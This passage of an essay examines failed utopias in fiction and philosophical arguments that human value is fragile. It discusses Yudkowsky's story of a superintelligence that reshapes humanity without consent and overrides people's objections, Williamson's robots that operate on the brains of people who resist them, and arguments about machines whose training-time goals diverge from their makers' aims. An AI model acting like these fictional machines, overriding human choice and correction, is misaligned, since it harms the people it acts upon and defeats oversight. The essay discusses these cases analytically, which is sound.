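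After describing more of the festival, the narrator asks whether the reader believes in the city and its joy. Assuming the answer is no, she describes one more thing. In a locked cellar room about three paces long and two wide, a child of nearly ten sits naked in its own excrement, terrified of two mops in the corner. It gets half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. It used to scream for help at night, and it still sometimes promises to be good if someone will let it out. Everyone in Omelas knows about the child, and knows that all the city's happiness would end that day if anyone cleaned it, comforted it or even spoke a kind word to it. The narrator then asks of the citizens, "Are they not more credible?"

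Many readers will find Omelas more believable once they learn about the tortured child. This is odd, because a happy city with a tortured child in it is still a happy city, so it can't be more probable than a happy city in general. The narrator also doesn't explain how a child's misery could produce good harvests, so the child gives readers more reason to doubt that Omelas could exist.

One explanation is that readers think people can be happy only if someone suffers in return, and here the child does. The narrator suggests another, which is close to Orwell's. The narrator says the citizens understand compassion because they know about the child, and that this knowledge gives their music and architecture a depth they would otherwise lack. The citizens seem more real because there is now some suffering in their lives. On either explanation, Le Guin shows that her readers prefer a world with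 a tortured child to one without, at least as something to believe in.

In the last paragraph, a few people who have seen the child leave the city, alone and for good. The narrator calls this "quite incredible". She can't describe where they go and says it is even harder to imagine than Omelas.

### What the child means

Le Guin took the idea from a lecture that the philosopher William James gave in 1891. James imagined a world better than the utopias of Fourier, Bellamy and Morris. Millions of people there would be permanently happy, on condition that one lost soul far away led a life of lonely torment. He thought people might be tempted, but would feel at once how hideous it would be to accept. Dostoevsky had put a similar question in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), which Le Guin had read as a teenager and forgotten.

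Omelas can therefore be read as an argument about trade-offs. Anyone who thinks only total happiness matters should approve of the city, so if the city is hideous, that theory is wrong. But Le Guin's citizens don't react as James predicted. Most are sickened when they first see the child but later come to accept its suffering. In a 2016 afterword, Le Guin insisted that the story leaves the question open.

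The story also makes sense as an attack on its readers. The narrator invents the city as she describes it, changing her mind about its temples and its drugs. She may be inventing the child too, because the reader has refused to believe in the city without one. Her questions to the reader are good evidence for this interpretation, which also explains the complaint about artists, since that has little to do with James's bargain. Le Guin's afterword is all about the bargain and doesn't mention readers' disbelief. That doesn't rule out this interpretation, because she also wrote there that a story may have no definitive reading and that readers can find valid meanings its author never intended.

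Le Guin gave an example from a young reader's letter. Sometimes the reader thought that everyone already lives in Omelas and goes about their business knowing of the child. At other times, after reading that a man had been waterboarded 103 times in a month, the reader thought that we are all in the cellar. Le Guin called this a painful and responsible way to read the story, though not the correct one. This reading fits the text less closely, because the people of Omelas cannot help the child without destroying everyone's happiness, whereas people in the real world usually can help.

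Readers also disagree about the people who leave. These people refuse to live on the child's misery, which may be admirable but does not help the child. According to Le Guin, some readers wrote to tell her what the people who leave should do instead. Others were angry that the condition was so cruel and arbitrary, and asked why nobody rescues the child. She replied that the condition is the rule of the game, as in chess. Their anger is a slight problem for Walton and Weatherson, because the rule is a fact rather than a moral verdict, and authors are supposed to be able to stipulate facts. Perhaps these readers accepted the rule and were angry about what it was used to excuse.

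### The expected hidden catch

Fifty years after Le Guin published "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", many readers who open a story about a happy city look for hidden suffering like that of the child in her cellar. Le Guin said editors had reprinted it more often than any of her other stories, and *Brave New World* and its successors had already taught readers to distrust contented citizens. If an author leaves out the catch, readers may imagine one. This would explain why utopias seem sinister even when their authors describe nothing bad.

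The theory of genre makes this plausible. Liao and colleagues describe genre expectations as quick and automatic. People expect a romantic comedy to end happily and a horror story to have a monster, and they might come to expect a perfect society to have a secret. Liao (2016) argues in *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* that, by default, real-world norms limit what readers imagine, but genre conventions can lift these limits. If conventions can make readers more accepting, they could presumably make them more suspicious too. But the experiment with the two mothers did not test happy cities or suspicion, so it supports only the general idea that genre matters.

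The other evidence is also indirect. Karnofsky pictured fake smiles when he read about *Walden Two*, but that community does have a compulsory code and people who enforce it. Le Guin evidently expected disbelief in 1973, but she was also trying to provoke it. Orwell complained thirty years earlier that utopias were dull. A reader who suspects that Wells's garden suburb has a torture chamber is unlikely to find it dull, so suspicion of a hidden catch can't explain Orwell's complaint.

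Even when readers do suspect a catch, their suspicion need not come from fiction. Governments that say all their citizens are happy are usually lying, and it is sensible to apply this knowledge to an invented country. Readers also know that stories need trouble, so if nothing has gone wrong early on, they will expect something to go wrong soon, whether or not the story is set in a utopia.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write one description of a happy town and tell some people that it opens a science-fiction story, others that it opens a children's book, and others that it comes from a travel article about a real place. They would ask everyone what, if anything, is wrong with the town. If dystopian fiction has made readers suspicious, the science-fiction group should suggest the most hidden flaws, especially those who have read many dystopias. If people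 are drawing on what they know of real governments, the travel-article group should be at least as suspicious as the science-fiction group.

An author can do little to ease readers' suspicion of a good world by telling them nothing is wrong. The narrator of "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" mentions early on that the city has no secret police, which may make a wary reader think of secret police for the first time.

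## How a failed utopia is constructed

Some readers suspect every happy city of having a secret. Their suspicion hinders a writer whose utopia is meant to succeed, but it helps one whose utopia is meant to fail, because there it is correct. Failed utopias are also much easier to plan. The writer picks an ideal that sounds sensible, such as that nobody should be lonely, and imagines a world that achieves it completely, so that everyone has company at every hour. She then looks for something people value that the ideal leaves out, in this case privacy, and invents a character who feels the loss, perhaps a widow who would like to cry for an hour without anybody comforting her.

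If the ideal is silly, readers learn only that silly ideals are bad. If the world achieves the ideal only in part, readers can blame the people in charge. The pigs in Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945) betray the revolution, so a reader can finish the book still believing that equality among the animals would have been good. And if no character feels the loss, the story becomes a thought experiment like Moore's world of pure pleasure, which readers can reject without feeling much.

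### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Yudkowsky followed this recipe closely in his January 2009 short story "Failed Utopia #4-2". Stephen Grass, a married man, wakes up in a windowless stone cell. He is younger and thinner, and a fingertip he lost long ago has grown back. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is with him, weeping and insisting that none of this is her fault. A withered old figure appears and tells him a fairy tale about a "very nearly wise" fool who found a young genie and brought it up to grant a wish. The woman explains more plainly that somebody built an artificial intelligence and got the programming wrong, and that it made itself extremely powerful.

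The fool wished for people to be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He knew the old stories about wishes that go wrong, so he took 107 precautions. The machine never wants to lie, to arrange people's lives from outside or to tamper with their minds. He taught it what he knew about happiness, such as that hard work is better for people than unearned wealth, and that love lasts longer than the pleasure of owning things.

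The machine has made sure that nobody will grow old. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence, and lesser injuries heal by themselves. Food is easy to gather, and people can thrive on cake. But the machine has worked out that men and women can make each other only "somewhat happy", so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere very far away, and created new partners to suit each sex. The weeping woman is the partner it made for Stephen. She is conscious and five minutes old. His wife Helen and his daughter Lisa are well and will have long, happy lives, but he won't be able to travel to them for decades, and Helen won't wait for him.

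When Stephen protests, the machine answers that it can predict every argument he will make. It knows that people would never have programmed it this way if they had foreseen the result, but the fool didn't program it to care about that. He also didn't make people's objections a reason for it to stop, because people can be wrong about what will make them happy. He did include a rule that it must die if 90 per cent of humanity asks for its death. The share reaches 89.8 per cent while they are talking, and a moment later the machine is gone, but everything it has done remains. Stephen walks outside and is sick on the new Martian grass.

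### How good precautions do harm

The fool's precautions are sensible, and they cause much of the damage. Small changes to what men and women want might have made them happier together, but the machine is not allowed to alter their minds, so it changes whom they live with. It has learned that hard work is good for people, so it leaves them to reinvent industry, which means Stephen has no way to call his wife, Helen. It has also learned that love matters, so it finds him someone who suits him better than Helen does.

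The precautions also rule out the usual objections to a world of pure happiness. The machine has told Stephen the truth, nobody has to live in an experience machine or take a drug, and there is plenty of work to do. A reader who still dislikes the result has to find something else wrong with it.

One obvious candidate is that nobody agreed to it. The 90 per cent rule looks like a way of asking for consent, but people can use it only afterwards, and it reverses nothing. (A reader of the story noticed that 90 per cent of humanity must include a great many small children, and wondered what else the machine had done to make itself so unpopular.)

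### What the machine left out

Yudkowsky had described another candidate just before, in his essay "Interpersonal Entanglement". It begins with a joke from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a big improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky agrees that many utopias are less fun than this, but he objects to the catgirls, by which he means attractive artificial partners who are not conscious.

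Yudkowsky argues that hardly anything people do is as complicated as romance, because it involves another mind. Lovers feel each other's pain, and each has to reckon with what the other wants. Someone who lives with a catgirl has no other mind to reckon with. If everybody lived that way, people would trade their most complex pleasure for a simpler one. Yudkowsky grants that there is a real problem, since men and women evolved with partly conflicting interests and neither sex evolved to make the other happy. But he thinks that withdrawing to artificial partners would only be running away from it. He would bet that a few small changes to behaviour or desire, on both sides, could solve 90 per cent of the needless frustration.

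This argument fits the story less well than one might expect. Stephen's new partner is conscious, so a life with her would not be a game for one, and Yudkowsky told readers that the others of her kind have their own personalities. The essay's remaining objections are that romance is more interesting with somebody who isn't made to fit your desires, and that humanity should stay together. Yudkowsky would like the species not to split up yet, but he says he can't quite argue that his wish should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

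The story's force comes mostly from the loss of a particular person, which the essay hardly discusses. Stephen loves Helen and has made promises to her. A more suitable woman doesn't replace her, any more than a better-behaved child would replace Lisa. If happiness is all that matters, his attachment to Helen counts only because breaking it distresses him, and the machine treats it this way when it apologises for making him temporarily unhappy. One reader suggested that if Stephen and Helen care enough about each other's happiness, they should both accept the new arrangement. Stephen might be glad that Helen is happy, but he also wanted to share her life, and he can't do that while he is on Mars.

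### *Brave New World*

The ideal in Huxley's *Brave New World* is a stable society where everybody is content. The World State achieves it by making sure that nobody has to want anything for long. Karnofsky quotes a scene where a Controller asks some students whether they have ever had to live with an unsatisfied desire. A boy admits that he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl, and agrees that the feeling was horrible. A world like this leaves out whatever depends on longing or risk, including most of love and literature.

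The citizens don't miss these things because the state has conditioned them from infancy, so Huxley needs an outsider to feel the loss. He uses John, known as the Savage, who grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico. John tells the Controller, Mustapha Mond, that he wants poetry, danger, freedom and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and to catch typhoid, and John says he claims all of these rights.

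In *Brave New World*, Mond wins his argument with John unfairly, by treating diseases such as typhoid as a condition of having poetry, when people can have poetry without them. John accepts these terms because the novel gives him only two places to live, the World State and the reservation. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley called this the book's most serious defect and said that if he rewrote it, he would also offer John a sane community.

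Karnofsky suspects that turning a utopia into a dystopia, which many people admire Huxley for doing, is "the kind of transmutation that writes itself". If detailed futures already strike readers as dull, uniform and alien, Huxley only had to exaggerate those qualities. His characters speak stiffly and express disgust at ordinary parts of our lives, and he describes the policies that keep everyone the same. If Karnofsky is right, a reader who recoils from the World State learns little about its ideal from that reaction, because she would recoil somewhat from any detailed future.

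That explains readers' reaction to the casual sex and the synthetic music better than their reaction to the nurseries. The World State deliberately stunts embryos to produce people stupid enough for dull work, and it gives babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers. Most readers would object to these practices even in a one-line summary. Huxley surrounds these real wrongs with customs that are merely strange, so a reader may come away equally sure that all of it is bad.

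### "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), the ideal is safety. Robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers, promising to serve and obey people and "guard men from harm". Their inventor, Sledge, designed them after a war over his previous discovery had destroyed his planet, so he had good reason to want people protected.

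Before the humanoids take anything away, Williamson shows what people will lose. His main character, Underhill, sells an older kind of robot that can barely serve soup. Underhill, who wanted to build power plants as a boy, comes home worried about his debts, fetches a hammer and mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door. He is whistling by the time he finishes. The next day one of his salesmen resigns, explaining that his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid politely tells him that people will soon stop driving because it is too dangerous. In its review of *The Humanoids*, a later volume that includes the story, Kirkus Reviews says the robots end up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new.

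The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, which leaves them happy. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids and fails. They operate on him too, and he comes back contented, with no memory of his past. Underhill is left sitting with folded hands, since there is nothing else for him to do. In a 1991 interview, Williamson connected the story with the atomic bomb, but also with his first years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in his crib too long. He had felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

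Stephen, John and Underhill all grew up outside the worlds that make them miserable. A failed utopia nearly always needs a character like this, because the better an ideal works, the fewer of the people born under it will complain. But an outsider's misery is harder to interpret. It may be the proper response to a real loss, or the pain of a change that the next generation won't feel. The ambiguity hardly matters in Williamson's story, because removing a man's objections by surgery doesn't show that they were wrong. Stephen's case is more difficult, because nobody has altered his mind and the machine expects humanity to be considerably happier in about a week.

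### One flaw and many good scenes

The recipe works on so many ideals partly because a single exception can refute the claim that a world is good. That claim covers the whole world, which must contain everything essential and nothing horrible, so no number of good features proves it. Le Guin needed only one cellar to condemn Omelas, but to clear the city she would have had to show every cellar and everything else that might have gone wrong.

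A few good scenes prove little about whether a whole world is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good world has to get fifty things right, and a long novel shows twenty of them going right. If each of the other thirty independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are right is only about 21 per cent. If the novel showed forty of the fifty, the chance would rise to about 60 per cent. Even a novel that showed all fifty would prove its world good only if everyone knew that the list was complete.

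Readers of Yudkowsky's story ran into this when they began to suggest improvements to the fool's list. Another reader made fun of them for adding precautions 108, 109 and 110, and recalled a joke from the cartoon *Futurama* in which an iceberg goes through all 7,000 hulls of a ship and somebody asks when humanity will learn to build one with 7,001. Another proposed a wish meant to cover everything, for a future in which he would not regret having made it. Someone immediately answered that the genie would remove his capacity for regret. That would be a perverse reading, since he had specified that his present self should be the judge, but he then had to explain how his present self could understand a whole future well enough to judge it.

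The invented numbers are too pessimistic in one respect, because a society's good features tend to occur together. A society that treats its prisoners kindly probably treats its children kindly too. But a book leaves out most of what its world contains. Karnofsky points out that real life is so rich that a fictional world often feels as if something is missing. If a utopia contains no jokes, a reader can't tell whether its citizens never joke or the author can't write jokes.

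The asymmetry holds only when the flaw is bad enough to outweigh everything else. A late train doesn't make a city bad. If value is fragile, the absence of one good thing can spoil a world as thoroughly as a tortured child does, and an author who writes a failed utopia has usually assumed an answer to whether it is. Readers don't normally demand proof, either. They believe that Elizabeth Bennet will be happy with Mr Darcy without seeing every year of the marriage. Logic explains why an author can't prove that a world is good, but it doesn't explain why most utopias fail to persuade readers, since they could do that without proof.

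### Readers who would accept Stephen's world

Many readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" did not find its flaw fatal. One asked what was bad about the scenario, given that men and women could meet again in a few decades. Another called it an "epic improvement" on the present and on almost every utopia they had read. This shocked Yudkowsky a bit. He wondered whether these readers were being contrary, and would have attacked the same world if he had called it a successful utopia. He also wondered whether women would be as relaxed about a companion story in which Helen wakes up with a made-to-order man.

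The commenters were hardly a representative sample, since many people on the website care a great deal about ending old age. But Yudkowsky then said he would probably press a button to swap our world for Stephen's, because people are dying now and Stephen's world would have more time to build a better machine. Another reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for a world much better than ours but much worse than it could be, and Yudkowsky approved.

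These answers weaken the story less than he seems to have feared. Billions of people no longer grow old or die of disease in Stephen's world, and this might well outweigh many broken marriages. Someone who thinks that love and promises matter for their own sake could therefore accept that world, as Yudkowsky did. To test whether only happiness matters, readers would have to compare it with a second world where people get the same youth, health and safety but nobody has to leave home. According to the machine, people there would be less happy. A reader who prefers the second world anyway believes that something besides happiness is good.

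Yudkowsky never describes this second world, though his argument depends on it. One commenter pointed out that the story relies on readers sensing some other possibility that is much better than both the present and what the machine made. The story left this commenter cold, and they thought this might be because they were in a same-sex relationship.

Even the better comparison combines several wrongs, because the machine uses force, breaks up families, separates the sexes and makes conscious beings to order. Readers proposed variations that would help separate these wrongs. In one, the machine calculates that everybody would be happier with a different human partner, pairs them off and sends former partners to different planets. That removes the artificial partners and the division between the sexes but keeps the force. Another reader complained that trapping people would turn almost anything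 into a dystopia, and imagined the new partners arriving on an otherwise unchanged Earth, which might just become a world with twice as many genders.

A reader who hates the original story but doesn't mind the unchanged Earth objects mainly to the force. For her, the story is a good argument for consent, but she learns little from it about whether men and women need each other. "Interpersonal Entanglement", however, is about a future that people choose. Men gradually leave with their catgirls and women with their catboys, until the two sexes live on opposite sides of the galaxy. If that future is bad, the freedom to refuse an artificial partner wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

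One early reader was most horrified that the men and women would no longer want to reunite by the time they had rebuilt spaceships. Four years later somebody replied, as if to a younger self, that this horror was partly political, because both of them wanted a world without strict gender roles and so wanted a world that divided the sexes to be terrible. If so, the reader's horror is weaker evidence about value, though not necessarily mistaken.

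### Critics of the story's treatment of women

Other readers criticized the author rather than the machine. One wrote that the story seems to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that men and women have no use for each other outside romance. The same reader said that even a five-year-old would have asked about his friends who are girls. Stephen never mentions a female friend or colleague, and the machine is the first to mention his daughter. The machine doesn't explain what has happened to gay people.

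Readers easily named other losses. One said that if she were sent to Venus, decades later she would still miss her father and want to know what the comic singer Weird Al Yankovic had been doing. Another thought science fiction fandom would suffer badly if half its members left the planet.

Defenders replied that the machine doesn't speak for Yudkowsky, and that the events take perhaps ten minutes, in which a man in shock learns he has lost his wife. More characters would have weakened the effect. This is a fair defence of Stephen's silence. The defence works less well for the machine, which can predict every argument he will make, yet whose only justification for dividing the species is what men and women want from each other as lovers.

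If the critics are right, Yudkowsky made the same sort of mistake as his fool. He wanted to show that a careful list can omit something people value, and his own picture of relations between men and women omitted friendship. That supports his general point, since it suggests that even someone looking for omissions will miss some, but it weakens this example. Readers who think men and women get on well enough won't believe they would be happier apart. They will think the machine is wrong about what makes people happy, and a world built on that error is no argument against happiness as an ideal.

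Yudkowsky could answer that the greater happiness is a premise of the story, which readers have to grant. Some readers found this hard. One said that the difference between the sexes seems tiny compared with the difference between autistic and non-autistic people, who get along fine when they try. Another asked whether the few people who differ psychologically from everyone else as much as men differ from women would get their own planets. By the machine's reasoning they should. The same reasoning seems to justify separating any two friends, since both could presumably be happier with companions made to fit them.

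## The argument that human value is fragile

The fool in "Failed Utopia #4-2" got most of his list right, and many readers thought that his machine's world was still better than ours. Yudkowsky's general view of such near misses is much harsher. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), published the same month as the story, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited, in reliable detail, both human morals and what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

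Yudkowsky didn't attempt a full defence, which he estimated would take him back through about three-quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The essay has a conclusion and sketches of several arguments, and readers have to piece together the premises from them.

### From goals to a worthless future

Yudkowsky thinks valuable things exist because something that values them acts to bring them about. Concerts happen, for example, because people who like music arrange them. He contrasts this with a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary machine that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. If it controlled everything, any music that remained would be an accident. One objection is that nobody made the Alps, yet many people value them. But the Alps are still there partly because nobody powerful enough to dismantle them has wanted to use the rock.

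He also holds that most possible minds wouldn't share human values, because those values come from the particular path that evolution took. His example is boredom. Any intelligent creature has reason to try new things, since it would otherwise miss better options, but only up to a point. A woman who has moved to a new city and wants the best possible dinners over the years should try restaurants until another experiment is unlikely to beat her favourite by enough to justify the bad meals along the way. After that, she should eat at her favourite for ever. Real people get tired of the food, because evolution gave them a liking for novelty that operates whether or not it leads to anything better. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of efficient goal-seekers would lack this liking and would explore just enough, then repeat the best thing they had found.

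Yudkowsky also argues that a mind lacking a human value would not notice the lack. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far cleverer than any person, would need a standard by which endless repetition counts as a mistake, and he says this standard exists only in human brains. People tend to assume that such a mind would see that repetition is pointless and rewrite its goals, but a paperclip maximiser would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips the change would produce.

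If all this is right, a future controlled by such a mind would not be designed to suit us. It might still be fairly good, just as plenty of people live happily in converted warehouses that weren't designed as homes. To conclude that the future would be worthless, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that losing any one of several human values would be enough to ruin it.

### Three imagined minds

He supports this premise by imagining minds that have almost all of human value but lack one thing. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things, so it has in effect become its own experience machine. The last mind makes real discoveries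 but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile", though he grants that some single losses would not destroy everything.

The mind without experience is the most persuasive of these examples. A hedonist has to agree that its future is worth nothing, and on most other theories of well-being it is hard to see who would benefit from the discoveries.

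The example of a mind that merely feels successful is more doubtful evidence that value is fragile. Most of Rowland's subjects preferred a real life to an equally happy simulated one, but Weijers's subjects split almost evenly when the simulated life was much more enjoyable. If losing touch with reality removed almost all of a life's worth, extra enjoyment could hardly make up for it.

If the mind that never gets bored replays one wonderful experience forever, someone who thinks that repetition adds nothing should still count that experience once. Its value is a tiny fraction of what billions of varied years could have held, but it isn't zero. Some people don't think that repetition is a loss at all. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reports that various friends of his would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or optimal lives inside experience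 machines. He adds that his circles are strange, and Inglis's survey suggests that his friends are unusual, since hardly anyone there welcomed a future of constant pleasure. But respondents could reject that future without thinking it worthless.

### Complexity without fragility

Complexity of value is a claim about how many things matter, while fragility is about what happens when one of them is missing. Either can be true without the other. Suppose ten goods matter equally and a world's value is their sum. Value is then complex, but a world that loses one good keeps nine-tenths of its value. Or suppose only two things matter, the number of people and their average happiness, and a world's value is one multiplied by the other. This is the simplest form of total utilitarianism, and about as simple as a theory of value can be. Value is still fragile, because a world has none if either number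 is zero.

Readers of failed utopias are good at listing the goods they omit, such as the friendships Yudkowsky forgot when he separated men from women in his story. Such a list is evidence that human value is complex, but it is evidence of fragility only if someone also shows how much value is lost with each omission.

### A missing value and a slightly wrong one

A mind could also have every human value but have some of them slightly wrong. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that the three imagined minds differ from us in quite specific ways, so they don't show that small differences are disastrous in general. Yudkowsky seems to make the general claim at times. He wrote that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what a machine built from it would fall rapidly.

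*Extremal Goodhart* is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument that human value is fragile. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Suppose a hostess judges her dinner parties by how much the guests laugh. Among the parties she might ordinarily give, more laughter goes with a better evening. A machine that maximised laughter would search every possible arrangement, including those that use gas or electrodes to make the guests laugh. Among the arrangements with the most laughter, laughing would no longer be connected to having a good time. The arrangement the machine chose would therefore be about as good as one picked at random, and nearly all random arrangements of matter are worthless.

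Carlsmith warns that someone still has to explain when and why the connection breaks down. A simple statistical model shows why this matters. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error. If values and errors both follow bell curves and vary equally, then on average half of a high-scoring option's lead over the typical option comes from its true value. A machine that searches harder will keep finding better options, though it would do better with a perfect measure. But if enormous errors are much more common than enormous values, the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and the machine ends up with an option about as good as the average one. So slightly wrong values may be ruinous or merely wasteful, depending on the kind of error they contain.

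Carlsmith states the thesis more exactly in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how good it is. In his formulation, value is fragile if, of all the long-run futures within reach, the one that a slightly wrong utility function ranks highest would probably be worth almost nothing by the correct one. He considers the existing arguments for this "fairly under-developed" but is willing to accept the broad worry.

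His formulation is about the *best* outcome by the wrong standard, so it applies only when something pursues its goal to the limit. Carlsmith suspects that creating the most cat-like image possible requires a much more accurate concept of a cat than recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs does. Most of what people do with their values is like recognising cats. Two friends may disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, but they can still rely on each other because they agree in almost every case they meet.

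Yudkowsky has moved away from the example of minds with one thing missing. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent machines. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the book puts little emphasis on the old thesis because current technology is too crude to produce a "close miss", such as a machine that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom. He expects a machine whose goals look more or less right in training but whose ideal outcome is nothing like what its makers hoped for, the same fault as the laughter machine's on a larger scale.

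### Goods that multiply

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that value could be fragile even without a runaway machine. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. People can do almost anything that harms nobody, they have many cultures to choose from, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is an unspoilt paradise where even the animals suffer very little. This future resembles the description of freedom and plenty that won Karnofsky's survey, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still lack most of the value that humanity might have achieved.

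They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well counts as 1. A future is worth 0.35 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 35 per cent chance of that best future and a 65 per cent chance of extinction. They use "eutopia" for any future worth at least 0.9, a far stricter definition than Yudkowsky's.

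A rich and contented society could go wrong in many ways without anyone complaining. If diversity matters, a future of nearly identical lives might lose almost all its potential value, however well each life went. People might own digital minds and use them as they pleased, which could be wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work. The law might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. People could also engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances when better ones were possible.

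To explain how one such flaw could remove so much value, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that goods such as happiness, autonomy and diversity may multiply together. If they added up instead, a surplus of one would make up for a lack of another. Suppose there are ten goods, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten goods at 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| Nine goods at 1 and one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
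| Nine goods at 1 and one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Someone who averages the goods rates the first two worlds equally, but someone who multiplies them thinks the first has lost about two-thirds of its possible value and the second has lost all of it. These two people agree about every fact in both worlds, so whether value is fragile depends on how goods combine, and a longer list of goods wouldn't settle it.

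Moorhouse and MacAskill also let the scores vary at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, even though the average score on each factor is 0.5. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent reach half that.

The same argument has been made about individual lives. Someone who has good relationships, money and interesting work but suffers from severe depression is only one problem away from an exceptionally good life. Yet her well-being may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well. The example is convincing up to a point, and it's hard to explain by simply adding up the good and bad parts of her life. But an ordinary life still has value, so the example is evidence that one problem can cause a large loss of value, not a total one.

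A good can also multiply the value of the others without being able to bring the total close to zero. If a complete lack of novelty only lowers its factor to 0.5, an otherwise perfect world without novelty keeps half its value, as in the table's last row. Only goods whose factor can fall close to zero make value fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. Consciousness is probably one of them. Jokes are a much less plausible candidate, although a world without them would certainly be worse.

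The total also depends on how many factors there are, and nobody has counted them. With ten random factors instead of five, the average future is worth about 0.001. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* considers the possibility of hundreds, which could make a typical future worth a hundred-billion-billionth of a near-best one. The count depends partly on how a theorist divides the factors. Happiness could be one factor or could be split into joy and contentment, and splitting it lowers the total unless the theorist adjusts the scores.

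*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one where humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. A world that was horrible in two ways could then score higher than a world that was horrible in only one.

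The first row of the table is a good test of whether to multiply at all. If a world where all ten goods are at 0.9 is worth 0.35, then a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of perfection and a 60 per cent chance of extinction would be better. Most people would surely keep the world they had. They could still believe that a world with one good at zero is worthless, for instance by taking the tenth root of the product, which gives 0.9 for the first world and 0 for a world with one good at zero. So someone can believe that one missing good can ruin a world without believing that many small shortfalls add up to a disaster.

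### Theories that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value *fussy* if, under it, only a narrow range of futures come close to the best one, and *easygoing* if a wide range do. They found it surprisingly hard to come up with a plausible easygoing theory.

Some hedonists think that twice as much pleasure is always twice as good. On this view, a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what it could have done, because about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach. Filling the other galaxies with happy people wouldn't be enough either. A few kinds of mind probably produce far more pleasure from the same resources than the rest. If the best kind is a simple machine in a state of bliss, then resources spent on people with friendships and careers are mostly wasted. Someone who values friendship and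 knowledge for their own sake would instead think that galaxies full of blissful machines were mostly wasted. A near-best future is hard to achieve under either theory, and a future that is near-best under one is nearly worthless under the other.

An obvious reply is to deny that value keeps growing with size. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider theories on which value has a maximum, and extra good things matter less and less as a world approaches it. This makes little difference if the maximum applies to the universe as a whole, because the universe is so large that everything humanity does is a tiny addition to it. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to the good things added.

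The upper limit might instead apply to the value humanity adds, and be low enough for a common-sense utopia to get most of the way to it. Suppose the theory limits the value of goods and bads separately, then adds the two. One happy solar system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, so one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spanning the reachable universe would then lose over half its possible value if it used even one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, according to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay.

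Alternatively, the theory could subtract the bads from the goods before it applies the ceiling. This does make it easygoing, but it also implies that if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that very strange, as most people would, and conclude that easygoing theories are unlikely to be true.

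Much of this fussiness is about size, which has little to do with Yudkowsky's imagined minds. A happy civilisation in one solar system may lack nothing that its citizens or anyone else would miss. It still rates lower on a theory in which value depends on how many galaxies are settled, a standard nobody would apply to Wells's utopia.

A future can also fall far short of what was possible without being almost worthless. The worthless futures Yudkowsky describes are dull and pointless, and nobody would mourn their loss. Moorhouse concedes, in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that his way of measuring a future's value can mislead. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all its pain removed might be worth a similarly tiny fraction.

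Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that their intuitions go the other way. Given a choice between certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years, they feel strongly that it would be right to take common-sense utopia. They decide that the feeling is mistaken because so many theories imply otherwise. Moore, by contrast, gave up hedonism when it implied a ranking of two worlds that he found absurd. A reader who is surer about common-sense utopia than about any theory of how value adds up across galaxies can reasonably give up the theory too.

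### Descendants who change

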